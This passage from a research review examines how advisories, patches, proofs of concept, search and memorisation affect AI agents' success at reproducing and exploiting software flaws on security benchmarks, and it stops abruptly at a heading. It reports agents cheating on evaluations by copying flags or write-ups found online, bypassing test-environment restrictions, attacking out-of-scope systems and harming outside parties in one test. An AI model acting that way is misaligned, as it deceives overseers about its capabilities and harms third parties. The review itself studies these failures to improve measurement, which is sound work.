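A map of a company network helped much less. Several agents gained little from it because they still had to work out which machines were vulnerable and how to get from one to the next. Gains were clearer at level 2, where agents were given CVE identifiers and other specific weaknesses. GPT-5.5 rose from 31.7% at level 0 to 46.3% at level 2. These percentages are consistent with 41 scored machines, which would make the gain about six machines per run.

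This is plausible given how the networks are built. Of the 156 machines, 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack, and agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. A map lists the decoys along with the other machines. With a CVE identifier, an agent can rule out most of the decoys and also knows what to try, so the level 2 gain combines the benefits of knowing where to attack and how.

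Extra attempts can replace some of this information. The scores above are averages over single attempts, although Liu and colleagues label them "Pass@3 (Avg.)". Under the usual definition of Pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, GPT-5.5's level 0 score rises from 16.1% to 28.2% in the web tasks and from 31.7% to 43.9% in the networks. Three uninformed attempts therefore achieved nearly as much as one informed attempt. An attacker who can try several times loses less from missing an advisory than the single-attempt scores suggest, although repeated attempts give defenders more chances to notice.

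### Crash traces, patches and triggering inputs

A crash trace, added at level 2, gives a more exact location than most descriptions, and a patch, added at level 3, shows what the developers changed. In CyberGym, the median patch changes seven lines in one file, and patches often add a missing check on a size or a value. Wang and colleagues found that both additions greatly improved GPT-4.1's success rate over level 1. Level 3 also includes the crash trace, so the gain from level 2 to level 3 shows how much the patch helps an agent that already knows where the program crashes.

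Once newer models have a description of a vulnerability, finding it in the code may no longer be their main difficulty. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, ran 12 configurations of Qwen models on ten CyberGym tasks at level 1. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card and had no internet access. Of 360 runs, 211 (59%) succeeded. In almost every run the researchers examined, including the failures, the model named the vulnerable function and correctly explained the flaw. Runs failed because the model couldn't turn its explanation into an input that reached the flaw.

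A crash trace would probably help little in those failed runs, where the function was already known. A patch might help more by showing the exact condition the input has to meet. However, there were only ten tasks, which CyberGym selected as a mix of easy and hard ones, so the balance between finding flaws and building inputs could differ in the full set.

No level of CyberGym gives the agent a triggering input, because producing one is the task. Longer inputs tend to be harder to produce. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved only about 10% of the tasks whose known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, and these made up 65.7% of the test. A longer input usually means that the program reads a more complicated file format, which a description of the flaw rarely explains.

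*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym ends. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and a PoC that triggers it, and must produce a working exploit. It succeeds only if it runs code with privileges it shouldn't have, which it proves by reading a protected flag. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Each flaw has a patch, but the researchers withhold it by default to make the conditions more realistic.

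Even with this much help, the agents failed at most tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced exploits for the intended flaw in 157 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 in 120 (13.4%), within two hours per task and with standard defences switched off. Some of the other tasks may be impossible, because not every flaw that crashes a program can be exploited. Wang and colleagues do not have a known exploit for every task. The failures therefore don't show how much the agents would have gained from further information.

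A PoC can also contain little of the eventual exploit. In one browser task, GPT-5.4 received a five-line PoC that made a testing version of the JavaScript engine stop with an error but caused only a harmless error message in the normal version. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying mistake, found another way to trigger it that exposed the program's memory, and eventually ran its own code. When the researchers turned the defences back on, it could no longer run its own code.

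ExploitGym lets testers withhold the description, the PoC and the patch separately, so they could measure how each affects exploitation. Its main results, however, compare models with these inputs fixed.

### Descriptions that point to the wrong flaw

A description helps an agent only if it is about the right flaw. Ding and Wu compared each CyberGym task's description, patch and program versions with the recorded crash on which the task is based, and found inconsistencies in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%).

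In 110 tasks, the description and the patch concern the same flaw, but not the one that caused the crash. In one task from Perfetto, a tool for recording how software performs, the description is about a return value in one component, while the crash happened in unrelated code that parses data. In another 14 tasks, the patch is right but the description is wrong or misleading. For nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, the description gives the wrong cause and refers to a function with a similar name to the vulnerable one.

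These errors arise because Wang and colleagues produced the descriptions by having GPT-4.1 rephrase the notes that developers wrote when they changed the code. If a developer's note was wrong, or the records linked a crash to the wrong change, the description was wrong too. They checked a sample of 300 tasks by hand and found that their filter, which was meant to remove uninformative notes, was 96% precise, but an informative note can still be about the wrong flaw.

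In the largest group, 205 tasks, the version that is supposed to be fixed still contains a flaw that fits the description. CyberGym accepts a PoC only if it crashes the vulnerable version and leaves the fixed version running, so an agent can follow the description correctly and still fail. In a task from rawspeed, a library for reading camera files, the developers had added a missing check to one branch of the code but overlooked a similar branch. GLM-5.3's PoC crashed both versions and was rejected. The remaining nine tasks have an unrelated patch, which does not affect level 1 because the agent is not shown the patch at that level.

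Agents can also pass by triggering the wrong flaw. The vulnerable and fixed versions sometimes differ by several repairs, and the official test does not identify which repair stopped the crash. In a task from HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text on screen, GLM-5.3 triggered a flaw in a different part of the program from the intended one. It passed because the developers had also repaired that flaw in the fixed version. When Ding and Wu required the PoC to trigger the intended flaw, GLM-5.3's score fell from 85.3% to 78.8%.

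| State of the task | Tasks | Passed the official test | Also triggered the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Fixed version still has a matching flaw | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
| Description and patch concern another flaw | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Misleading description only | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Unrelated patch only | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |

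The drop comprises 99 tasks. Ding and Wu concluded that the PoC triggered another flaw in 89 of them and lacked the evidence to decide the other ten. These judgements are less reliable than the official scores. A program compared the crash traces, and a language model judged nearly all the cases that the traces did not settle. No one has independently checked the results. The audit of the task materials is better supported, since reviewers who rechecked 90 tasks without seeing the original labels changed only two of the labels.

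Some descriptions concern the wrong flaw, which makes accurate descriptions look less useful than they are. GLM-5.3 triggered the intended flaw in 86.3% of the consistent tasks but 34.5% of those where both the description and the patch concern another flaw. If it had done as well on these 110 mismatched tasks as on the consistent ones, it would have solved about 57 more, raising its overall score by nearly 4 percentage points. This is a rough estimate because the groups may also differ in difficulty, and some of the mismatched tasks also have a faulty fixed version.

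Passes on the wrong flaw are harder to account for because they can raise the score both with and without a description. Suppose that an agent's level 0 score would fall by x points if only the intended flaw counted. GLM-5.3's level 1 score falls by 6.6 points under that rule, so the access effect of the description would change by

x − 6.6 points

The official scores understate the effect of the description if x is larger than 6.6 and overstate it if x is smaller. Nobody has measured x for GLM-5.3. On the mismatched tasks, where the agent had no accurate description, 40% of its passes triggered another flaw. If the same share of level 0 passes were on the wrong flaw, x would exceed 6.6 whenever the level 0 score was above about 16%. The true share could be lower, since an agent without a description can't be misled by one.

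### How the scoring rule changes what a description is worth

The same question arises for exploits, where the two ways of scoring give very different results. In ExploitGym, capturing the flag proves that an agent broke in but doesn't show how, so Wang and colleagues have AI judges read each successful run and decide whether the agent used the flaw it was given.

Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, with 120 through the intended flaw. The gap between the two models is therefore 16 tasks when all flags are counted, but 37 when only intended exploits are. GPT-5.4 used the intended flaw much more consistently, in 54 of its 65 successful attacks, but it broke into far fewer systems. A model that looks for other routes can therefore seem worse at using a description even when it is the more effective attacker.

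The researchers read some of the runs to see why the agents changed course. Usually, an agent was studying the intended flaw when it noticed a more useful one nearby. More rarely, it decided that the intended flaw couldn't be exploited and searched the rest of the program. In the first case, the description may still have helped by leading the agent to the right part of the code, but counting only exploits of the intended flaw leaves out that benefit.

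The scoring rule can change how much the extra information appears to help, as an invented example shows. Suppose Mythos Preview had attempted the same 898 tasks without the description or the PoC and captured 150 flags, 30 of them by finding the intended flaw by chance. If every flag counts, the extra information would add 226 − 150 = 76 tasks, or 8.5 percentage points. If only intended exploits count, it would add 157 − 30 = 127 tasks, or 14.1 points. The second figure is larger because an agent that doesn't know which flaw to use will often miss it, even if it breaks in easily by another route, and the stricter rule counts those attacks as failures.

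A developer deciding how urgently to fix a particular flaw needs to know whether an agent can exploit it, but someone estimating whether a system would survive an attack should count any successful break-in. CVE-Bench suits the second purpose because it accepts any route to one of its eight effects, which is why AutoGPT could do better without a description. AgentCyberRange checks which web page an agent attacked, so its web hints look more valuable than they would if every successful attack counted.

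Results under the stricter rule also depend on how accurate the judges are. Two of the ExploitGym researchers labelled a sample of successful runs by hand and agreed on firm labels for 58. The GPT-5.5 judge matched all 58. The Claude Opus 4.6 judge matched 56 and wrongly accepted the other two, which used an unrelated flaw. Opus was the only judge for the Mythos Preview runs, so the figure of 157 intended exploits may be slightly too high. The count of 226 captured flags doesn't depend on either judge.

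## Live search during an attempt, and what the model knows without it

An agent that can search chooses what to read, whereas in tests with fixed information levels the tester chooses. The agent often searches after learning something about the target that the tester's material doesn't include, so search can help more than a fixed hint. The effect of search is also harder to measure, because the model may have already learned some of the same information in training.

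### What a search can supply

Search probably helps an agent most by matching a software version to its advisories. An agent that notices Tutor LMS 2.7.0 on a website can search for that name and version, find the CVE description, and try to exploit a known flaw instead of looking for an unknown one.

Product documentation can fill some of the gaps that advisories leave, such as how the software is normally installed, which features are on by default and what a valid request looks like. Tool manuals help the agent use its scanners and debuggers correctly. Public exploit code can spare the agent most of the remaining work, or supply one missing detail, such as the value GPT-4 lacked when Rohlf tested it without search.

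Agents mainly retrieve documents through an ordinary web search or from a document store, a fixed collection that the tester assembles beforehand. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program splits the stored documents into passages, finds the ones closest in meaning to the agent's query and adds them to the model's input. A real attacker would use the web, but researchers mostly test with stores, because the web changes from day to day and because a store lets them know exactly what the agent could have read.

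### How retrieval goes wrong

An advisory for version 2.7.0 doesn't help an agent attack a site that has moved to 2.7.1, and a site may not reveal its version. Agents also mix up versions even when they have the right information. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) built CVE-GENIE, a system that reads about a published flaw and tries to reproduce it. Its agents first have to install the vulnerable version of a program, but some models tested for that job installed the latest version instead.

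Documentation can be wrong. The installation guide for one version of the Lunary platform gave incorrect locations for configuration files, and agents that followed it failed. Public exploit code often breaks too, because it may contain memory addresses or settings that were correct only on its author's computer.

Many search results are also irrelevant. In *CRAKEN*, Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) gave agents a document store and had a language model check the retrieved documents for relevance. Only 43.8% passed. The model then wrote short hints based on the documents, and 72.7% of the hints failed a check for unsupported claims. When a check fails, CRAKEN rewrites the query or the hint and tries again, but an agent without such checks would act on the bad hint. Shao and colleagues also warn that someone could plant instructions in a document to manipulate the agent that retrieves it.

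Even accurate documents can worsen results by filling the context window. CVE-GENIE normally has one model condense the advisory, patch and other material before any other agent sees it. When Ullah and colleagues removed this step and gave all the agents the raw documents, the system reproduced nine of 15 flaws instead of all 15. The agents had the same information but struggled to interpret it, and ran out of context more often.

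### Document stores switched on and off

CRAKEN provides the largest comparison with and without retrieval, though it uses capture-the-flag tasks rather than CVEs. Shao and colleagues started with D-CIPHER, an existing system in which a planner delegates tasks to other agents, and added a retrieved hint to each delegated task. They compared the two systems on 200 competition tasks with five models, spending at most $3 per task. The hints came from 1,298 write-ups of past competition tasks. The researchers excluded write-ups from CSAW, the competition that the 200 tasks came from, so that agents couldn't look up the solutions.

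*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of store, one of general security references. It contains the CWE list of software weaknesses and material from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on web security. The paper's system divides an attack between agents that analyse code, plan, run commands and evaluate the results. The scores below appear to be for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since they match that model's results elsewhere in the paper.

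| System and model | Test | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAKEN, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200 competition tasks | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| CRAKEN, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200 competition tasks | 17.5% | 18.5% |
| CRAKEN, GPT-4o | 200 competition tasks | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| CRAKEN, GPT-4.1 | 200 competition tasks | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| CRAKEN, DeepSeek V3 | 200 competition tasks | 3.0% | 2.0% |
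| Co-RedTeam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | BountyBench, Exploit | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| Co-RedTeam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | BountyBench, Detect | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Co-RedTeam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cybench (competition tasks) | 55.2% | 59.1% |
| Co-RedTeam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CyberGym | 30.2% | 31.5% |

The store made very little difference in CRAKEN. Across all five models, the agents solved 127 of 1,000 attempted tasks without it and 129 with it. Shao and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from retrieval, but GPT-4.1, the third best of the five without the store, solved four fewer tasks with it.

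The highest score was 22%, three points above D-CIPHER, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a store that also records how concepts in the documents relate to each other. This was the best of several versions tried on the same tasks, so some of the gain may be luck. Other versions did worse than having no store. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% with a store of general code examples, 16.0% with a store of attack code, and 15.5% with both of these and the write-ups. Adding more documents can evidently make it harder to find the useful ones.

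Co-RedTeam's documents improved its results on all four measures, but only slightly. BountyBench has 40 flaws, so the 7.5-point gain on its Exploit task means three more flaws exploited, and the gain on its Detect task means one more detected. Feedback from running commands mattered far more. Without any, Co-RedTeam's score on the Exploit task fell from 60.0% to 12.5%.

Co-RedTeam also has a long-term memory, where it records what worked and what failed on earlier tasks. Without this memory, its score on the Exploit task fell by 20 points and its CyberGym score fell by 8.9 points. These notes may help partly because they are more specific than a general reference. CyberGym often has several tasks from the same project, so a lesson from one could apply directly to another.

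Documents closely related to the flaw seem to help much more than general ones. The PoC templates that Yu and colleagues provided raised exploitation scores by 20 to 23 percentage points, although their agents had the CVE identifier and so knew which template to look for. The comparison with the table is rough because the tasks and models differ, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone.

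Research on penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, provides only weak evidence about retrieval. *PentestAgent* (2024) uses RAG, as one part of a larger system, to make up for language models' limited knowledge of the field. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) tested the effect of adding retrieval from HackTricks, a public collection of hacking techniques, but with only one model and two target machines, and on an agent that already had two other improvements. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that retrieval has helped most with listing the services and accounts on a target and with gaining higher privileges after breaking in. Both tasks involve many small facts about particular programs and versions, which are easy to look up but hard to work out.

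None of these experiments measures what live web search adds when an agent attacks real CVEs. A clean test would run the same model on the same flaws and change only whether it can search, but such tests are rare. The small gains from document stores shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of live search, because the web contains advisories and exploits for the tested flaws.

### Gathering the documents before the attempt

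CVE-GENIE shows what an agent can do with most of the public information about a flaw. A program starts from the CVE record, downloads the source code of the last vulnerable version, and follows links to the patch and security advisories. A model condenses this material, then other agents install the software, write an exploit, and write a program that checks whether the exploit works. Separate "critic" agents review each stage for mistakes and cheating, such as building a fake version of the software that is easier to attack.

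Ullah and colleagues ran CVE-GENIE on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, using OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They allowed up to three attempts per CVE and limited attempts to $5 and 45 minutes. The system reproduced 428 flaws (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failures, the average cost per success was about $5.44. For comparison, setting up one application and reproducing its exploit for CVE-Bench took 5 to 24 hours of human work.

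The 51% depends on more than exploitation, because CVE-GENIE also has to build its own target. In a smaller test on 60 CVEs, it installed the software correctly for 32, produced valid exploits for 16 of those and wrote a correct checking program for 15. Almost half of the attempts therefore failed before any attack began. An attacker targeting a website that is already running can skip the installation, but would face the same problems if they built a private copy to practise on.

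More documents would have prevented some of the failures. CVE-GENIE couldn't reproduce any of the flaws in Discourse, a program for running online forums, because the installation guide only links to a web page that its agents couldn't open. The agents spent their budgets searching the source code for instructions instead.

Ullah and colleagues tested which documents mattered by removing some of the information about 15 flaws that the system had reproduced consistently. They again allowed three attempts at each flaw.

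| Information available | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| Description, advisory with PoC, and patch | 15 of 15 |
| Description and patch | 11 of 15 |
| Description and advisory with PoC | 10 of 15 |
| Description only | 9 of 15 |

The researchers chose flaws that the system could already reproduce, so the score could only go down. The effect on an average flaw could be larger or smaller. The differences between the lower three rows are too small to rank the documents, since the 95% interval for nine successes out of 15 is about 36% to 80%. The experiment does show that a description was often enough, at least for flaws that were fairly easy to begin with. Agents given only the description succeeded nine times, the same number as agents given every document in raw form.

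Patches and PoCs can partly substitute for each other. One of the 15 flaws is in sqlparse, a Python library that interprets database commands, and lets an attacker crash a program with deeply nested input. Without the advisory, CVE-GENIE found the developer's test for the fix in the patch, and this test closely resembled the published PoC. The attempt took nine minutes and cost $0.67. With only the description, the agents had to work out an input themselves. They failed once, then succeeded with an input different from the published one. This took 20 minutes and cost $4.50 in total.

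The full set of 841 gives a better idea of what a PoC is worth. For the 25 most common kinds of flaw, CVE-GENIE reproduced 178 of 319 (56%) when the advisory included a PoC and 117 of 271 (43%) when it didn't. The benefit varied a lot by kind:

- For cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser, the success rate was 46% both with and without a PoC. The standard techniques are well known, so an agent probably learns little from one more example.
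- For flaws that expose sensitive information, it was 75% with a PoC (15 of 20) and 22% without one (5 of 23). What leaks, and where, depends on the individual program.

This comparison was observational, so advisories with a PoC may also be more detailed in other ways or concern flaws that are easier to demonstrate.

The paper's summary figures point in the opposite direction. It reports that 231 of the 428 reproduced flaws had no PoC and that about 49% of all 841 lacked one, which would mean a success rate of 56% without a PoC and 46% with one. Those rates are hard to reconcile with the breakdown by kind. If the labels were swapped and the 231 flaws did have a PoC, the rates become 54% with one and 48% without, which fits much better.

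### What an offline model may remember

An offline agent still has whatever its model learned in training. General knowledge, such as how a certain kind of flaw works, is part of the skill a test is supposed to measure, and the model can also use it against new software. But remembering a particular advisory or exploit raises the score on old flaws without helping with a flaw nobody has written about yet.

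Ullah and colleagues used only flaws published after their models' knowledge cut-off, but the models could still have seen patches for some of them, because developers often release a fix before anyone announces the flaw. The earliest flaws in the set were published in June 2024, the month after the cut-off for o3 and o4-mini. The paper's claim that this method "ensures zero prior exposure" is therefore too strong. A gap of several months between the cut-off and the earliest publication date would make prior exposure less likely.

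A model's training data can also include similar flaws in the same program. Lunary accounts for 35 of the 428 flaws that CVE-GENIE reproduced. Earlier cases of missing permission checks give an agent a good indication of where to look for others. Splitting flaws by date also doesn't rule out search, since GPT-4 could have used it on the newer flaws in the 2024 experiment.

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested agents on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent got a short description of the flaw, the patch and the source code, but no proof of concept. It had no web search tool but could run commands in its test environment, and Lee and Brumley do not say whether those commands could reach the internet. Each model had three runs of up to 300 turns per flaw, with all of V8's usual defences on.

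The test records how far an agent gets, from running the faulty code to running code of its own. In between, it has to trigger the flaw, use it to control data inside the sandbox (a barrier meant to contain damage) and then get past that barrier. These are the results for five of the nine models, counting the best of three runs:

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Controlled data inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
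|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch made the faulty code easy to find, and each of the nine models reached it for at least 38 of the 41 flaws. After that, their results varied widely, even though they had the same documents. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's Codex software instead of their own harness. No other publicly available model did so in any version of the test.

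An exploit withheld from the agent may still be public. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that people have published write-ups of these flaws and that a model could have memorised them. Their instructions begin "You have NO prior knowledge of any vulnerability" and tell the model to ignore anything it thinks it knows about a CVE. This can't erase what a model has memorised, though it may discourage the model from relying on a vague memory.

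The scoring offers more protection. It runs each submission several times with a different memory layout, so an exploit with fixed addresses fails. None of the 429 attempts containing such addresses earned credit. Many of those addresses were probably guesses or values from an earlier run, so the count is weak evidence of how often models recalled a published exploit. A model could also remember an exploit that works out the addresses as it runs, which would pass. Lee and Brumley say their scoring "does not reward" memorisation, but this is true only of exploits copied with their original addresses.

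Other evidence suggests that memory doesn't explain most of Mythos Preview's lead. The other models probably had access to many of the same write-ups in training and still made almost no progress beyond the sandbox. Mythos Preview also carried out an attack that Lee and the original exploit's author had discussed privately and rejected as too complicated to work reliably, so the model is unlikely to have read about it. Splitting the results by publication date would be a better test, but the paper doesn't do this.

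Besides showing where a flaw is, a patch often includes a test that triggers it, as happened with sqlparse. Lee and Brumley considered removing these tests from the V8 patches but left them in, so the agents sometimes had a partial PoC. This makes the early stages easier but probably helps less with getting past the sandbox.

A model can't rely on a remembered advisory if none exists for the flaw it needs. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real phones, databases, web browsers and other systems without planting flaws in them, and gives the agent only a goal and a starting position. In one challenge, the agent controls an ordinary app on a phone and has to copy a file from the Downloads folder. The agent proves success by obtaining a hidden value that it could reach only by breaking the system's security.

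Irregular reports that models completed some challenges and found previously unknown flaws, including a combination that gave access to private information on a phone. It is still reporting the flaws to the affected vendors and has promised a fuller account of the results. Until then, there is little basis for judging how often models succeed or how hard the challenges are. Irregular has to estimate the difficulty in advance because nobody knows of a solution.

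A target without a planted flaw can still contain flaws that are already public. Irregular deliberately includes some older software versions with known flaws and labels them separately. Flaws in the newest versions can also become public over time. A flaw that one model discovers in June may have an advisory by September, and a second model could then look it up or have learned about it in training. Irregular therefore compares models only if they were tested at the same time and on the same versions of the software and challenges.

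This method removes memory of a particular flaw but not knowledge of the product. A model trained on the source code of the PostgreSQL database and years of reports about its past flaws has an advantage over one that wasn't. This usually isn't a problem for the test, because the model would have the same advantage in a real attack.

### Separating search from memory

A tester can measure the effects of search and memory together by running an agent with and without search on flaws from before and after its model's training cut-off. In the invented scores below, each column covers 100 flaws, and the agent gets only the target's address.

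| | Flaws from before the cut-off | Flaws from after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | 45% | 25% |
| Search on | 60% | 55% |

With search off, the agent can neither look up nor remember the newer flaws, so its 25% on them reflects its general skill and what it learns from the target. Its 45% on older flaws also includes any help from memory. With search on, its 55% on newer flaws shows how well it uses information that its model has never seen, and its 60% on older flaws reflects a combination of search, memory and skill.

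Search adds 30 points for the newer flaws but only 15 for the older ones, probably because the agent had already learned some of what it would otherwise have had to look up. A tester who used only old flaws would therefore underestimate the benefit of search for newly published flaws by half.

Memory seems to be worth 45 − 25 = 20 points, but the older flaws might also be easier. The bottom row helps to estimate this. If an agent with search gains nothing further from memory, the remaining 5-point gap between old and new flaws must have another cause, such as a difference in difficulty. Subtracting it gives

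(45 − 25) − (60 − 55) = 15 points

for memory. This assumes that a difference in difficulty changes both rows by the same number of points. The estimate is probably on the low side. Older flaws have had more time to attract write-ups and public exploits, so search may help more with them, and that would account for some of the 5 points. Memory may also still help an agent that can search, for example by suggesting what to search for.

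Even 100 flaws per column are too few for a precise answer. If the four scores were independent, the 95% margin on the 15 points would be about 19 points either way, so the true value could be zero. The margin is likely to be smaller in practice because the agent attempts the same flaws with search on and off. With independent scores, reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,400 flaws per column. Few tests of complete exploits are close to that size, although CVE-GENIE's 841 flaws show that automation could make it feasible.

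The runs in the "off" row also have to be properly offline. If an agent took a ready-made exploit for a newer flaw from Metasploit, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the test by Luo and colleagues, that success would count towards the 25% and make the agent seem more skilled than it was. The "on" row can also overstate skill if a search returns the test's own solution, since the agent then gets credit for copying an answer.

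## When a search returns the test's own answer

An agent attacking a real flaw may find a public exploit for it online. An attacker can find the same exploit and use it on any system that still has the flaw, so the agent's success is evidence about real attacks. In a capture-the-flag task, a search may instead return the flag itself or a write-up explaining how someone solved the task. Using either one is answer lookup, which has no counterpart in a real attack because there is no published solution for breaking into a particular company's network.

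In Google's kernelCTF competition, security researchers submit working exploits for real flaws in the Linux kernel, along with detailed write-ups. Wang and colleagues built some of ExploitGym's 193 kernel tasks from these submissions. An agent that found the right submission online would have both the solution to its task and an exploit for a flaw that unpatched computers still contain.

The exploit would probably fit the test better than it fits most real targets. ExploitGym's kernel tasks start from the competition's kernel images, and small differences between kernel versions or settings can break an exploit. A tester could ask the agent to attack a different build of the same kernel. The agent could still copy the exploit but would have to adapt it, as an attacker would.

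### CAISI's search of old transcripts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, searched the records of its past tests for cheating and published the results in November 2025. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that agents solved the task by looking up the answer in at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from past hacking competitions. CAISI found three cases involving OpenAI's GPT-5 and one involving its older model o3. The agents reached the web through their general tools for running commands and Python code, and sometimes copied the flag from a walkthrough.

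If four cases make up 0.3% of the logs, there were roughly 1,100 to 1,600 logs, and most of them probably came from models that never succeeded in this way. The rate for GPT-5 alone must have been higher. Three lookups would be 7.5% of its runs if it attempted each task once, or 2.5% if it attempted each task three times. CAISI says only that the number of attempts varied by model.

There were too many transcripts for people to read, so CAISI had three language models review them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that each reviewer received the transcript, the score, the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The reviewers rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful case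 that CAISI reported.

The 0.3% is a lower bound because these checks could remove false alarms but couldn't recover lookups that the reviewers had missed. It also leaves out cheating that doesn't involve search. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, for example, a problem with the scoring let agents pass in 4.8% of the logs by crashing the target server without exploiting the intended flaw.

### AISI's count of rule-breaking

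AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers a much wider range of behaviour. AISI counted any action an agent took as a shortcut to the goal if it was outside the task's scope or against its rules. Examples include searching for solutions online, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. A language model read the full record of each run and flagged attempts.

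The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the percentages from AISI's charts. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8% of runs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1%, GPT-5.5 at 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6% and GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, so GPT-5.4's rate is equivalent to 67 runs.

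These percentages cover all the rule-breaking that AISI detected, not just online searches. AISI names online search as one of the common kinds but gives no separate rate for it in the text. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol searched for solutions the most, while the Claude models more often bypassed restrictions on their test environment. The totals give only an upper limit on the lookups that AISI detected, which for GPT-5.4 is 67 runs. The actual number is probably far lower.

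The totals also include failed attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result and says that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. It warns that its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

### Why other tests found far more lookup

Agents look up answers much more often when they have a search tool and no rule against it. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues ran 22 models once each on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty, with web search available and no mention of cheating in the instructions. The agents passed 210 of 506 runs, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Nearly all the cheating was by web search, and in the few other cases the agent looked for the flag in its own test environment.

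The 37.1% and CAISI's 0.3% have different denominators. As a share of all runs, the 78 passes come to 15.4%. CAISI also used a narrower definition, counting a case only if the lookup led directly to the solution, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search aimed at the particular competition or task, even if it returned nothing useful. They also tested newer models. Another audit they cite found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

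In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested D-CIPHER, the agent system that CRAKEN also builds on, with and without web search. They ran it on 180 older competition tasks with three models. With search, the success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In the logs, they found 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag and eight in which it followed a write-up. One agent found a software package, published with the benchmark, that contained all the flags.

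The two success rates correspond to 68 and 130 solved tasks out of 540, a gain of 62. The logs contain 71 answer lookups, which could account for the entire gain. Some of those lookups may have been repeated attempts at one task, or may have involved tasks that the agent could have solved anyway, so search may still have given some legitimate help. But the 11-point gain can't be used to estimate what search would add in a real attack. The agent also had instructions to begin every task with a web search, which probably made answer lookups more common.

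### Cheating or resourcefulness?

CAISI calls looking up answers cheating even if nobody told the agent not to do it. In *Background*, it argues that a score's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. CAISI's Cybench instructions hadn't prohibited looking up flags or walkthroughs, so the agents in its four cases may have broken no stated rule, but their scores still did not measure hacking skill.

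Lee and colleagues point out that competitors normally begin by looking up techniques and similar flaws, and that nobody considers this cheating. This is a reason to let agents search, since without it they would work under a restriction that human competitors don't have. But Lee and colleagues still count using a write-up as cheating. Competitors in a live contest can't normally find one, because people publish write-ups after the contest ends.

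AISI's *Incident Report* says AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its tests on simulated networks because a capable human attacker would have it. After agents in one test took harmful actions against outside people and systems, AISI now requires a specific reason for allowing access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also accepts that full internet access may sometimes be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities.

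CAISI's current rules for CVE-Bench prohibit looking up exploit code or detailed analyses of the flaw. Agents may download the program's source code, as human researchers would. An earlier version banned looking up any additional details of the vulnerability, which CAISI decided was too broad. Any attacker would look up the material that is still banned, so the current rules make sense for testing whether an agent can write an exploit, but not for testing whether it could break into an unpatched server.

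Whether a lookup should count therefore depends on what the tester wants to claim:

| Claim about the agent | It used the task's flag or write-up | It used a public exploit for the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| It can write an exploit itself | Don't count | Don't count |
| It can break into systems with publicly known flaws | Don't count | Count |
| It can find and use whatever is online | Count | Count |

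Rohlf's objection to the 2024 GPT-4 experiment applied only to the claim in the top row, because an agent that copies public exploits can still attack unpatched websites.

Looking up answers takes some skill, and GPT-5 succeeded at it more often than o3 in CAISI's tests. An agent good at finding write-ups may also be good at finding public exploits. But testers who want to measure its skill with public exploits should have it search for those instead, since an exploit usually needs adapting and is harder to use than a flag copied from a write-up.

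### Scoring the same runs three ways

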